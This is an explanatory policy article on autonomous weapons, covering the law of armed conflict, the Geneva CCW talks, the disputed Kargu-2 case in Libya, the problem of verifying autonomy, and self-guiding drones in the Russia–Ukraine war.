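# Autonomous weapons: how they are used, where states and companies stand, and the attempts to regulate them

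## What counts as an autonomous weapon, and the law that already applies

An autonomous weapon identifies, selects and attacks targets by itself once a person has activated it. A land mine, which explodes when somebody steps on it, works on the same principle in its crudest form, and navies have relied on automatic guns to shoot down incoming missiles since about 1980. Drones have since become cheap, software has become good at recognising objects in video, and armies that lose contact with their drones to radio jamming have a strong reason to automate the rest of the flight. No treaty deals with autonomous weapons as a class, but the general law of armed conflict covers them. Governments have met in Geneva since 2014 to argue about whether that law is enough.

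Definitions of autonomous weapons vary, but most share a common core. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position paper from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), whose mandate includes promoting the law of armed conflict, defines them as weapons that, once activated, select and engage (apply force to) targets without human intervention. United States policy has its own definitions, and the states meeting in Geneva settled on a description in September 2026, but both are similar to the ICRC's.

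Simple and sophisticated weapons use the same mechanism. Sensors measure something in the surroundings, such as heat, shape, speed, weight or a radio signal. The weapon compares the measurement with a target profile, which is a stored description of a type of target, and strikes if they match. The person who switches the weapon on therefore knows what type of target it should hit, but not which one, or exactly where or when. This does not require artificial intelligence, as in a mine, where the target profile is a certain weight on a plate.

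### One attack, five steps

An attack on an armoured vehicle at the edge of a wood has five steps. Somebody or something has to detect the vehicle, which means registering that an object is there, and then identify it as an enemy troop carrier, a friendly one or a tractor. The third step is to select it, out of everything in view, as the target. The last two are to engage it and to assess what the strike did and whether to strike again.

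| Step | Remotely piloted drone | Semi-autonomous weapon | Human-supervised system | No person involved after activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Person, by video | Person, often with software | Machine | Machine |
| Identify | Person | Person | Machine | Machine |
| Select | Person | Person | Machine; a person can veto | Machine |
| Engage | Person | Machine, on the chosen target | Machine; a person can stop it | Machine |
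| Assess | Person | Person, often through another camera | Machine and person | Machine, or a person later |

A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets, or specific groups of targets, that a person has selected. The pilot marks the vehicle by the wood on a screen, and terminal guidance (software that steers the drone through the last part of its flight) takes the drone to it even if jamming has cut the link. In a human-supervised system, the operator can only veto an attack, and only if there is enough time to do so. If no person takes part after activation, people must make all their judgements before launch. A soldier loads the profile of this type of vehicle, draws a box on a map, sets a time limit and launches the drone. People might not learn what it struck until another drone flies over.

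Under the ICRC's definition, only the two right-hand columns describe autonomous weapons. Autonomy in navigation does not count, and neither does "locking on" to a target that a person has already chosen. Software that only proposes targets for people to approve, of the kind used in Gaza and Iran, also falls outside the definition. The distinction is less clear than it looks in the table when an operator can select a group of targets. The group might be three tanks on a bridge or every vehicle on a ten-kilometre road, and the larger it is, the closer selecting it comes to loading a target profile.

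Autonomy therefore describes a weapon's functions and how it is used, and only loosely the machine itself. A crew can fly a small drone by hand or let it lock on to a truck they have marked. With different software, they could send the same drone to search a field for anything that looks like a truck. Only the last use makes the drone an autonomous weapon, and an investigator may be unable to tell from the wreckage how it was used. This makes it harder to report incidents and draft rules.

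### Two weapons with a long record

The Phalanx, an American gun mounted on warships, is an example of supervised autonomy. In automatic mode, its radar searches the sky, its computer uses an object's speed and course to calculate whether it threatens the ship, and the gun fires. The radar tracks both the shells and the target, so the system can correct its aim and detect when it has destroyed the target. This all happens within seconds, because a missile flying just above the waves leaves the crew no time to discuss whether to fire. Sailors watch and can stop the gun from firing, or choose a mode in which it fires only on an operator's command.

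Israel's Harpy is a loitering munition, a drone that circles over an area and destroys itself by striking a target. Its crew programs a search area and launches it from a canister. When the drone's receiver picks up a radar signal that matches one in its stored library, the drone dives at the source. Nobody chooses the particular radar after launch. The Harpy has been in service since the 1990s and drew fairly little protest for most of that time, presumably because air-defence radars are clearly military and their signals are hard to confuse with those of civilian equipment. But the signal does not show whether civilians live near the radar.

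These two are fairly typical of the autonomous weapons that armed forces have fielded. The ICRC finds that armed forces use most of these weapons against missiles, radars and warships, in places without civilians, and that a human operator supervises nearly all of them in real time. Many are fixed in place. Mines are the main exception to this pattern of use. The ICRC worries that militaries are relaxing the limits that kept the other systems tolerable as they pursue swarms, use artificial intelligence in targeting and develop loitering munitions for a wider range of targets.

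### The rules of war

International humanitarian law (IHL) governs conduct in armed conflict whatever the technology. Its main rules on attacks are in Additional Protocol I of 1977, a supplement to the Geneva Conventions. An encyclopedia entry, *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*, lists 175 ratifications as of June 2025. The United States, Iran and Pakistan signed the Protocol but never ratified it, and Israel, India and Turkey have not signed. Several of the states that matter most for autonomous weapons are therefore outside the treaty, but the rules of distinction, proportionality and precautions still bind them as customary law.

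All three rules bind people. Article 57 of the Protocol addresses "those who plan or decide upon an attack", which the ICRC reads to mean that a commander cannot delegate the judgement of whether an attack is lawful. A person using a rifle or a piloted drone judges a particular target at a particular moment, but the user of an autonomous weapon has to judge beforehand. The ICRC therefore holds that the user must be satisfied at activation that every strike the weapon might carry out would be lawful, across the whole area and for as long as it stays active.

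The ICRC acknowledges that lawyers disagree about whether an attack begins when the weapon is activated or only when something triggers its sensor, and whether ten strikes by one weapon make one attack or ten. The ICRC holds that each engagement is an attack and that each begins at activation. It points to the rules on mines, several of which apply from the moment a soldier lays the mine. A problem with the view that an attack begins only at the trigger is that the duty to check the target would arise when no person was there to perform it.

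**Distinction** requires the parties to a conflict to tell combatants from civilians, and military objectives from civilian objects, and to attack only combatants and military objectives. An object can become a military objective through its nature, location, purpose or use, provided that it contributes effectively to military action and that destroying it offers a definite military advantage at the time. A tank remains a military objective because of its nature, but a pickup truck carrying soldiers to the front is one only while it is used that way. Anyone who sets a drone to strike trucks of that shape must therefore rule out the possibility that families are fleeing in similar ones, and must not launch it if they can't.

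People are harder still to identify as lawful targets, because a soldier who is surrendering, unconscious or too badly wounded to fight is protected from attack, and that status can change in seconds. To a sensor, a man putting down his rifle may look much like one about to shoulder it. The ICRC finds it difficult to imagine realistic combat in which an autonomous weapon aimed at people would not carry a significant risk of breaking the law. This view is partly a forecast about technology, and better recognition software could weaken it for easy cases, such as a soldier standing in the open with raised hands. Software would probably help less with another of the ICRC's examples, which depends on motive, something a camera cannot record. A civilian who steals weapons from an army base loses protection during the theft if the aim is to help the enemy, but keeps it if the aim is personal gain.

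**Proportionality** forbids an attack when the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. A commander who sends an anti-radar munition to circle over a town for two hours must consider the chance that the radar will be beside a block of flats when the munition dives. If that strike would be disproportionate, the commander must shrink the area, shorten the time or use another means of attack.

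An older disagreement about how to measure military advantage complicates this. The United States, Britain, France and several other countries hold that one should weigh the advantage of an attack as a whole, not of its isolated parts. The ICRC partly agrees. In its view, when loitering munitions strike several radars as part of one operation against an air-defence system, the user may assess the value of each strike in light of the whole operation. Without such a link, the user must justify each strike separately. For a weapon capable of many strikes, the way advantage is measured could decide whether its use is legal.

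**Precautions in attack** are the steps that spare civilians: verifying the target, choosing the means that will do the least incidental harm, giving a warning where circumstances permit, and calling off an attack that turns out to be unlawful. Attackers must do what is feasible, meaning what is practically possible in the circumstances, taking military considerations into account. Suppose a unit has both an autonomous drone and a piloted one, and the pilot could break off the attack if a bus pulled up beside the target. The rule may then require the unit to use the piloted drone. In the ICRC's view, a built-in safeguard, such as a timer that deactivates the weapon, does not satisfy the duty by itself.

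**Weapons reviews** begin before a weapon reaches the battlefield. Under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. A weapon can fail review if it is indiscriminate by nature, meaning that nobody can direct it at a specific military objective or limit its effects. The ICRC would class as indiscriminate a weapon whose behaviour its users cannot understand or predict, including one that goes on learning after launch, and it compares using such a weapon to firing blind. An army that updates the recognition software in its drones after buying them must review them again if the update changes how they select or engage targets.

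On paper this is a strong filter, but how well it works depends on each government, because Article 36 doesn't specify how to carry out a review, as an ICRC guide notes. The ICRC's *Legal review of new weapons* recommends starting the review as early as possible and finishing it before anyone uses the weapon. The ICRC's *Review of new weapons* reports that only a few countries are known to have formal review procedures. Article 36 also doesn't require states to publish their findings, so two governments could review the same drone and reach opposite conclusions without having to explain why.

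**The Martens clause**, named after Fyodor Martens, a Russian delegate to the Hague peace conference of 1899, protects people in cases that no treaty covers. In the Protocol's version, they remain under the protection of custom, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". A drone that kills people based on a sensor match is therefore not permitted merely because no treaty mentions it. Lawyers have long disagreed about whether the clause can forbid a weapon by itself or only guides the reading of other rules. The ICRC's paper mentions this dispute but does not address it further.

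Almost no government disputes that these rules apply. *Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis of LAWS* (Persi Paoli, Puscas and Afina, 2026), written for the UN's disarmament research institute, says governments disagree about how the law applies and whether it needs adding to. Supporters of a treaty argue that the law's core principles took shape when only humans could make these judgements, and that without common rules each country will follow its own approach. The opposing position, under discussion in Geneva since 2018, is that IHL applies in full and is already clear enough. The compendium also cites earlier research by the institute, which found that many of the differences over autonomous weapons are long-standing differences about IHL that the new technology has sharpened. This casts doubt on the claim that the existing law is clear, but it also suggests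 that a treaty which merely restated the old principles would leave the old disagreements unresolved.

### The Geneva convention and its consensus rule

These arguments take place within the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty adopted in October 1980 and in force since December 1983. The United Nations Treaty Collection's *Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons* lists 128 parties. According to the Arms Control Association's *Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) At a Glance*, the convention itself contains general provisions and procedures, while the bans and restrictions are in separate protocols, and a state must accept at least two of them to join.

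The five protocols so far cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and unexploded munitions left by wars. Any party may propose another. UNODA, the United Nations disarmament office, cites the 1995 laser protocol as a case of states banning a weapon before anyone had used it. Supporters of a protocol on autonomous weapons have this precedent in mind.

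The parties meet every year, and every fifth year they hold a Review Conference instead. According to the United Nations' *Meetings and Documents*, these meetings set the mandate of the expert groups that do the detailed work, and states outside the treaty and non-governmental organisations may attend as observers. Decisions need consensus, which in practice means that no party objects. According to the report of the CCW Group of Governmental Experts (2022), the group also conducts its work and adopts its report by consensus.

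A protocol binds only the states that join it, but any party can prevent the others from negotiating one. In 2021 the expert group failed to adopt a substantive report, and the Belgian chair had to issue the draft as a personal summary. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, attributes much of the failure to Russia and a handful of others, particularly India and Cuba. At the Review Conference that December, most countries wanted to open negotiations on binding rules. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021) held Russia, the United States, India and Israel primarily responsible for preventing those negotiations, while Arms Control Today's *Conference Makes No Progress on Robotic Weapons* singled out Russia and the United States. Human Rights Watch campaigns for a treaty, but the accounts agree on Russia's role and on how the blocking worked.

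The consensus rule can delay even procedural decisions. At a CCW meeting in November 2024, Russia would confirm the rules of procedure only if the parties restricted observers, so they met informally, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW meeting made informal due to Russia's objections to civil society* (2024). Defenders of the rule usually argue that it keeps the major military powers in the talks, and that limits on autonomous weapons would achieve little without them.

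The talks have moved slowly. In 2013 the parties agreed to discuss lethal autonomous weapon systems, known in Geneva as LAWS, and they held informal meetings of experts in 2014, 2015 and 2016. The 2016 Review Conference replaced these with the Group of Governmental Experts, open to all parties, which first met in November 2017. By 2019 the group had adopted eleven guiding principles, among them that IHL applies fully to such weapons and that humans remain responsible for decisions to use them, and the parties endorsed the list that year. After the failure of 2021, the group produced a short report in 2022 and a fuller one in 2023. In late 2023, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the parties gave the group a new mandate to formulate by consensus "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its ...". This wording left open whether the instrument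 would be binding, and the mandate did not authorise negotiations.

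## The Kargu-2 drone in Libya, 2020

In 2020, forces fighting for Libya's UN-recognised government used a small Turkish attack drone, the Kargu-2, in their campaign to drive a rival army away from Tripoli. Press reports in 2021 described this as possibly the first time an autonomous weapon had attacked people. They relied on a short passage in the 548-page *Final report of the Panel of Experts on Libya* (2021), written by the UN panel that monitors the arms embargo on the country. The passage does not make clear whether the drones chose their own targets. This is hard to find out, which affects any treaty that would restrict autonomy.

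### The offensive around Tripoli

Khalifa Haftar, a commander whose power base is in eastern Libya, attacked Tripoli in April 2019. By the end of the year his forces controlled the approaches to the city and had the advantage in the air. According to the panel, Turkish help reversed this. Turkey signed a military agreement with the Tripoli government in November 2019, then sent frigates, air-defence missiles, jamming equipment and advisers. The Tripoli government announced a counter-offensive on 27 March 2020, and by early June its forces had pushed Haftar's away from the capital.

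The panel wrote that armed drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2", along with other loitering munitions, "hunted down and remotely engaged" supply convoys and retreating fighters. It said the autonomous systems were "programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity between the operator and ...", and that this amounted to "a true 'fire, forget and find' capability". Soldiers call a missile "fire and forget" if it needs no guidance from them after launch, though they have usually picked its target. "Find" implies that the weapon also looks for the target.

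The Kargu is a quadcopter with an explosive charge. STM, a Turkish state-owned company, makes it, and the Turkish armed forces have had it since 2018. According to STM's *KARGU and ALPAGU Head to Europe* (2026), one soldier can carry it and launch it within a minute. It can fly for about half an hour and up to ten kilometres away, and its sensors work by day and night. Users can swap its anti-personnel warhead for an armour-piercing one in the field.

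### What the panel did not establish

The panel described how the drones were programmed, but it did not say that a particular drone selected a particular target without an operator, or whether Libyan or Turkish personnel launched it. The missing data link doesn't prove that the drones chose their own targets. A drone can also fly without a link towards a truck that its operator marked a few seconds earlier, which would make it a semi-autonomous weapon. And because the panel wrote "or", a reader can't tell which attacks ordinary piloted drones carried out.

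The sentence about programming might describe a different weapon. The panel's list of arms that reached the government's side includes the Harpy, an Israeli drone that hunts radars, which the panel identified on 6 April 2020. A Harpy finds its own targets without a data link, so "fire, forget and find" would describe it exactly. This is a guess, but the wording allows it.

The panel also did not report that an autonomous weapon had killed or injured anyone. The phrase "significant casualties" in its next paragraph refers to Haftar's Pantsir air-defence systems. James Vincent, a journalist at The Verge, applied the phrase to Haftar's forces as a whole. Rešlová's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* reproduces his article as teaching material for the ICRC's online casebook. The Daily Star, in *New era of robot war may be underway unnoticed*, attributed the words "autonomous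 mode" to the panel, whose passage does not contain them. The usual date for the attack, March 2020, which appears in press accounts such as that of the American radio station WRVO (2021), is also uncertain. The government announced its offensive that month, but the panel's narrative gives no date for any strike by a Kargu-2. The panel identified the drone in Libya on 27 May.

The panel gave little evidence for the passage by its own standards. To show that a cargo ship, the Bana, had carried weapons to Tripoli, it used written testimony from three crew members, photographs from on board, a fuel receipt from the port and the ship's tracking data. For the drones, it offered a one-page graphic on the Kargu-2 and a footnote covering its whole account of how the fighting changed. The footnote lists confidential military sources, reporting by the UN mission in Libya, two think-tank papers, the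 panel's own analysis and social media commentary. It does not show which of these supports the claim about programming.

This is probably because the panel had no need to prove it. It was investigating breaches of the arms embargo, and Turkey breached it by delivering the drone, whatever the software did afterwards.

### The maker's account

STM denied the story. Its chief executive, Özgür Güleryüz, told Nikkei Asia in 2021 that the Kargu-2 attacks only after an operator presses a button, and that the operator can cancel at any time before it strikes, the EurAsian Times reported. He said the drone's autonomous functions are only for navigating and for distinguishing people, animals and vehicles. İsmail Demir, then head of Turkey's defence procurement agency, also rejected the claim, but said, "Technologically, we can put this capability on the field." According to TurDef's *Demir Denies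 UN Report*, he added that Turkish forces engage only targets they have identified with certainty. STM repeated its position in January 2026, writing that an operator controls both target detection and the attack.

Around the time of the UN report, however, STM advertised both autonomous and manual use, and learning algorithms that let the drone respond to "stationary or mobile targets (i.e. vehicle, person etc.)". At an arms fair in Istanbul, STM (2025) presented a video in which six Kargus fly in formation and detect a mock vehicle and a group of people. The swarm then divides automatically, and three drones with anti-personnel warheads dive at the people while three with armour-piercing warheads dive at the vehicle. The same summer, STM called a version that homes in on radio signals "fully autonomous".

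The denials and the marketing are compatible if a person approves the attack and software does everything else, though "fully autonomous" would then be an exaggeration. But a programmer might then be able to remove the approval step fairly easily. What STM showed in 2025 is weak evidence of what its drones could do in Libya five years earlier.

### How analysts read the passage

Zachary Kallenborn, a drone warfare researcher who was among the first to write about the passage, leans towards believing it. He told The New York Times, in *A.I. Drone May Have Acted on Its Own in Attacking Fighters* (2021), that the panel's text "heavily implies, but does not state" that a drone acted autonomously and harmed someone. In *Autonomous weapons aren't science fiction* (2021), published by his own university, George Mason, he took it as known that the drone had an autonomous function and reduced the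 dispute to whether an operator had decided to use it against people.

Ulrike Franke of the European Council on Foreign Relations told The New York Times that the panel had not said how independently the drone acted, how much oversight people had or what effect the drone had on the war. She saw nothing groundbreaking in Libya because loitering munitions with a good deal of autonomy had already appeared in several conflicts. Jack McDonald, who teaches war studies at King's College London, accepted that the Kargu-2 could operate autonomously but saw no proof that it had. He also noted that the same fighting involved howitzers and long-range missiles, which makes it hard to attribute a death to any one weapon.

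UNIDIR's *Libya's UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons*, a commentary from the UN's disarmament research institute, suggests that the drones could probably pick out moving objects on video, and perhaps tell people from cars, but could not set priorities or plan tactics. If they only locked on to objects and tracked them, they were closer to a heat-seeking missile. Under the ICRC's definition, though, a drone doesn't need to plan tactics to count as autonomous. Even one that could only crudely detect moving people would qualify if no operator chose which of them to attack.

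On the published evidence, government forces used the Kargu-2 in Libya. The drone could plausibly attack without an operator's approval, although STM disputes this. The only published evidence that a crew let it do so is one sentence based on anonymous sources, and no published source links such an attack to a particular victim.

In the Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021), the law professor Hitoshi Nasu asks whether the drones can be used in line with the law of armed conflict, which he thinks matters more than whether their use in Libya was a historic first. Retreating soldiers are lawful targets but the badly wounded are not, and software might detect that one man has dropped his rifle but not that another is unconscious. In Nasu's view, a commander who knowingly uses a drone that cannot spare the wounded or unconscious may in effect be ordering that no quarter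 be given, which is a war crime. A court judging the Libyan case would still need to know whether a person or the software picked the target.

Later writing has not settled the Libya case. *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) discusses a similar unconfirmed claim from Ukraine and calls it potentially the first publicly reported use of fully autonomous weapons against people. This implies that the article does not count Libya as an earlier one.

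### Why autonomy is hard to verify

Kallenborn told The Verge that a Kargu-2 looks the same whether or not somebody is using it autonomously, because autonomy depends on its programming. The drone also blows itself up when it strikes. Bode and Watts (2023), in *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability*, note that nobody can recover such weapons after an attack, and that little public information exists about their technical capabilities or the orders under which crews use them. Fragments may identify the model and perhaps the supplier, which is enough for an embargo case, but they are unlikely to show whether a soldier triggered the attack.

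A bystander's video would show a quadcopter diving, but not whether an operator had ordered the attack. A recording of radio traffic would be more useful, but still ambiguous. If the link was live, it might have carried only pictures back to the crew, with no command to attack. If there was no signal, the drone might have been finding its own target, or jamming might have cut the link after the operator marked the target.

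An intact drone is better evidence, whether soldiers capture it or inspectors open it at the factory. But UNIDIR warns that even examining a weapon's internal parts will not always reveal what it can do. Examining one drone also can't show how a crew set a different one on the day of an attack, and an army can change the software after the inspectors leave. UNIDIR gives little weight to what the parties say, since contractors' boasts about artificial intelligence and governments' assurances that a person is always in control are often about equally unreliable.

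A ban on weapons that act on their own would therefore depend on something other governments can rarely observe. A state could break the ban and deny it, and would struggle to clear itself if it were falsely accused. If STM's account of the Kargu-2 is true, the company has no easy way to prove it.

### Logs, investigations and technical limits

Stored logs would come closest to answering the question left open in Libya. The control unit could record the software version, mode, search area and target profile before launch, then the operator's commands and any video sent back. These logs would have to be kept on the ground because the drone destroys its own memory. Straight after the strike, the army could give a neutral body a digital fingerprint of each file, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the contents. The file itself could stay secret until an investigator had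 grounds to ask for it.

Such a log would show which mode the crew chose but not what the drone's sensors detected after it lost contact. A government could also still falsify the record before taking the fingerprint.

Logs also help only if somebody can demand them. The Libya panel had a Security Council mandate, but when it asked Turkey, Jordan and the United Arab Emirates about arms supplies, it received either no reply or no detailed one. Stronger formal powers may not change much. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a party request a "challenge inspection" of another party it suspects of cheating, but none has ever taken place, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025).

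Technical limits that inspectors can check would avoid some of this. A manufacturer could wire the warhead so that it arms only on a signal from the operator, or leave out the processor that target recognition needs. Inspectors can look for a physical part more easily than they can judge what software will do. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that arms control has relied on physical measurements that trained experts can validate independently, and that nothing comparable exists for AI.

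Even physical measurements are hard to trust, although an instrument such as a neutron counter is much simpler than a drone that recognises people. Under New START, a nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia, inspectors who brought their own radiation detectors had to send them, or copies, 30 days ahead, and the host could spend eight hours partly taking them apart. Each side feared that the other had tampered with the equipment, and *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (2024) describes authenticating such devices as an unsolved problem.

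Baker (2023) argues in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that, with enough preparation, verifying AI agreements in general need be no harder than verifying nuclear ones has been. But his argument concerns AI development that depends on thousands of specialised chips, while the software that makes a piloted drone autonomous can fit on a memory card.

Governments also have reasons to refuse inspection. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) notes that states are reluctant to reveal their full military capabilities. Logs and code would help an enemy work out what a drone recognises, and so how to disguise a truck from it. They could also be used as evidence against the officer who ordered the launch. A compulsory arming signal has a more immediate drawback, because jamming could then stop the attack. Jamming is a large part of why armies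 in Ukraine want autonomy.

Rules about visible results would be easier to enforce. An investigator can often establish that a drone struck a person on foot in a town without knowing anything about the drone's software. But such a rule would avoid the verification problem only if it also covered piloted drones, and few armies would give those up.

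## Drones that find or follow their own targets in the Russia–Ukraine war

Russia and Ukraine both use drones that can carry out part of an attack without a pilot. With most of these, a pilot marks a target and software steers the drone into it. Others find their way across enemy territory without satellite signals, and a smaller number search an area for a type of target, such as a truck or a radar. The evidence is better than for the Kargu-2 in Libya, because Ukrainian specialists have taken captured drones apart, but most of it comes from the two armies or from manufacturers.

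Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defence minister, put drones' share of battlefield strikes at 95 per cent, according to *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes* (Thomas, 2026). That figure includes ordinary piloted drones and does not show how many drones used software to find or follow a target.

### Why the war rewards autonomy

The most common attack drone is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small aircraft carrying explosives, which the pilot steers by live video. It needs a two-way radio link, which a jammer can drown out with noise. The link is usually least reliable at the end of the flight, because the drone drops low, where hills and trees block the signal, and the target may carry its own jammer. A pilot can fly ten kilometres without difficulty and lose the picture over the last few hundred metres. Even software that can steer the drone only over that last stretch is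 therefore very useful.

Ukraine is also short of people. Kateryna Bondar, a former adviser to the Ukrainian government, interviewed dozens of Ukrainian officers, officials and manufacturers for *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study published in March 2025 by CSIS, a Washington think tank. She found that the Ukrainian military's central aim is to take soldiers out of direct combat, because Russia has far more of them. Flying an FPV drone by hand takes long practice, but soldiers can learn to use one with autonomous features in half an hour to a day.

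Targets may also be visible only for seconds, as when a truck crosses a gap between two woods, and a tired pilot watching a grainy picture can easily miss them. A Ukrainian soldier quoted in Martyshchenko's *«Знайшов – уразив. Уже без оператора»* ("Found it, hit it, with no operator now") said that the software detects a target from a kilometre away and puts a square on it when the pilot may not see it at all.

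Some drones avoid jamming without autonomy by trailing a fibre-optic cable that carries the video and the commands. These now make up 70 per cent of the drones that Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth, according to *20% to 70%* (Vivdych, 2026). The pilot stays in control until impact. But the cable's weight shortens the flight and limits the explosives a drone can carry, and cable doesn't work for a strike a hundred kilometres away. Jamming is therefore a stronger argument for autonomy at long range than near the front, where armies can use cable instead.

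### Holding course onto a marked target

In the simplest form of terminal guidance, the pilot places a frame around an object on the screen. A small processor on the drone then searches each new video image for the same patch of pixels and steers to keep it in the centre. It can do this without identifying the object.

NORDA Dynamics, a Ukrainian company founded in 2024, sells this guidance software in a module called Underdog, which soldiers fasten to an ordinary drone. According to DroneXL (2026), a trade site, early versions could guide a drone over the last 400 metres to its target, and the summer 2025 version could do so over 2,000. The CSIS study, a few months older, put the range of such software at about one kilometre on average in combat and up to two in optimal conditions, so the maker's figure is probably a best case. The Fourth Law, another Ukrainian company, makes a guided FPV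 drone called the Lupynis-10-TFL-1. It appears at a test site in *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (Kakissis, 2026).

The clearest Russian example is the Molniya, a fixed-wing drone made of foam and plywood that volunteers first built in garages. Bondar (2026) describes it in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*. Once the operator has locked on to a moving target that stands out from its background, the Molniya follows it and continues the attack even if its link to the operator fails. It can't tell an armoured vehicle from any other object. The basic strike version reportedly cost about $300 at first.

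The Lancet, a better-known Russian loitering munition that costs about $50,000, shows why makers' claims need checking. Its manufacturer, ZALA Aero, says that improved neural networks let it hit weak points on a vehicle, and has publicised a strike on a fast Ukrainian naval drone. Ukrainian specialists who studied the footage told CSIS that the Lancet's flight path looked like that of a drone controlled by a person. A Lancet operator said in an interview that he can switch on software called "Ira" for the final approach, so the Lancet probably has some automatic guidance, but how much that guidance does is disputed.

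All these weapons are semi-autonomous because the pilot decides what to strike. Longer lock-on ranges reduce the pilot's control somewhat. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers 400 metres in about 14 seconds but needs 72 seconds for 2,000 metres. In that time, a bus can pull up beside the target or a soldier can surrender, and a pilot who has lost the link can't call off the attack.

The Bumblebee, an FPV drone from the American company Perennial Autonomy, uses recognition software to identify possible targets, "which the human operator then chooses from", a source close to the company told Janes, a defence publisher, in April 2026. The source added that the company deliberately built it not to be fully autonomous. But if the software puts a square around something the operator can't make out, as the Ukrainian soldier described, an operator who chooses that target is relying on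 the software's identification.

### Navigating without satellite signals

Jammers can also block satellite navigation or feed a drone false positions. Ukraine's defence ministry described its solution in a June 2026 statement carried by Ukrinform's *ШІ проти ворожого тилу* ("AI against the enemy's rear"). A downward-facing camera records roads, rivers and the outlines of buildings, and an onboard computer finds the drone's position by matching them against satellite photographs stored before the flight. Other software plans the route beforehand, using intelligence on the positions of Russian radars and the folds in the terrain that would hide a drone from them.

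Bondar also examines Russia's V2U, which uses a laser altimeter and stored terrain profiles for a similar purpose and can fly low for long distances without GPS.

Navigation of this kind does not make a weapon autonomous under the Red Cross definition. When a drone flies to a particular fuel depot, a planner has chosen that depot before launch, much as with a cruise missile. According to Janes, a Russian security source quoted by the state agency TASS in September 2026 said that most of the autonomous drones striking inside Russia fly pre-programmed routes. The danger is that a navigation error could send a drone into the wrong building, with nobody watching to stop it.

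The same computer and camera can, however, serve another purpose once the drone arrives.

### Searching an area for a class of target

According to the Ukrainian ministry's statement, the software takes control as the drone nears its assigned map square, and analyses the video for equipment whose silhouettes it has been trained to recognise. If the target is an air-defence position, the software identifies a launcher or radar, marks it automatically and puts the drone into a dive. The ministry adds that networks can be trained to ignore decoys by checking geometry, surface texture and engine heat.

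As described, this is an autonomous weapon, because it picks the individual launcher after people choose the square and the type of target. The statement does not mention an operator approving the attack, but it is a short public explanation and may leave that step out. It also gives no error rate for recognising targets or decoys.

"Middle strike", as the ministry calls it, has become one of Ukraine's main uses of AI in the war. Ukrainian units have hit trucks, fuel tankers, railway cars and vessels as far as 150 miles behind the front, according to The War Zone's *Inside Ukraine’s AI-Enabled Drone Campaign Targeting Russian Logistics Deep Behind The Lines*. One of the main weapons is the Hornet, also made by Perennial Autonomy, which was founded by former Google head Eric Schmidt. Ukraine has had the Hornet since spring 2025, according to Militarnyi's *American Hornet*, which draws on Russian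 studies of the wreckage.

The Hornet's software classifies and ranks the objects it sees, but an operator approves the target over a Starlink satellite connection before the drone strikes, according to UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian outlet that cites the German newspaper BILD. *Intermediate-Range Strike Drones* (2026), a commentary from the Singaporean institute RSIS, instead says that AI guidance removes the need for a link and makes such drones immune to jamming. These accounts can both be true, because the operator needs the connection to approve a target but the drone can do without it afterwards.

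If the connection fails before anyone has approved a target, the drone could turn away, hit a fixed point chosen earlier, or pick a target itself. This depends on a software setting, and nothing published about the Hornet shows which one crews use. Ukraine has described the third option at least once. It said the drones that hit Russian aircraft in June 2025 used AI to find and strike their targets when they lost signal, according to the headline of Business Insider's *Ukraine says the drones that hit Russian aircraft used AI*. People had chosen the airfields beforehand, so the software had a narrow task.

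Russia's V2U is the best-documented candidate for a weapon that works without any operator. It carries a warhead of up to three kilograms for 40 to 60 kilometres. Its computer is an Nvidia Jetson Orin module, and Ukrainian analysts report that it runs YOLOv5, a widely available program for recognising objects in images. V2Us that Ukraine intercepted in June and July 2025 contained a mobile-phone modem that an operator could have used to communicate with them. Those intercepted in October and November had no modem or other external communication system, so nobody could have approved their targets after launch.

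As with the Kargu-2, the lack of a link to an operator does not by itself prove that the drone can find its own targets. But investigators also found a powerful image processor and recognition software, which a drone flying to fixed coordinates would need only for navigation. Bondar concludes that Russia has "likely" fielded a fully autonomous system, which seems a fair reading of the hardware.

Bondar's evidence about how the drones behave is weaker. According to a Ukrainian report, seven V2Us left their planned route in May 2025 after detecting a concentration of vehicles and civilians, circled, and then attacked together. She treats this as the group choosing its target autonomously. But the drones intercepted over the following two months still had modems, so an operator may have redirected the seven. She also suggests that V2Us recognise one another by markings painted on their wings,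 but acknowledges that she inferred this from images.

### What the hit rates measure

The most widely quoted figures come from the 2025 CSIS study, which puts the success rate of attacks at about 10 to 20 per cent for piloted drones and about 70 to 80 per cent for drones that steer themselves onto the target. According to the study, a unit needs one or two self-steering drones to achieve what used to take eight or nine piloted ones. This is consistent with the success rates, which imply that a hit takes five to ten piloted drones on average, or fewer than one and a half self-steering ones.

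The numbers are imprecise despite this agreement, because they come from interviews, some of them with people who sell the software. Success is also loosely defined, since Ukrainian forces expect a strike within a "reasonable radius" rather than on an exact spot, so a near miss may count as a hit even if the targeted truck survives.

The whole difference can be credited to software only if the attacks being compared are also similar. Skilled units might receive the modules first, or use them against vehicles that stand out well from the background. The result also depends on whether the count begins at launch or at lock-on. Counting from lock-on would overstate the success rate, because it leaves out drones that crash or get shot down before terminal guidance could help them.

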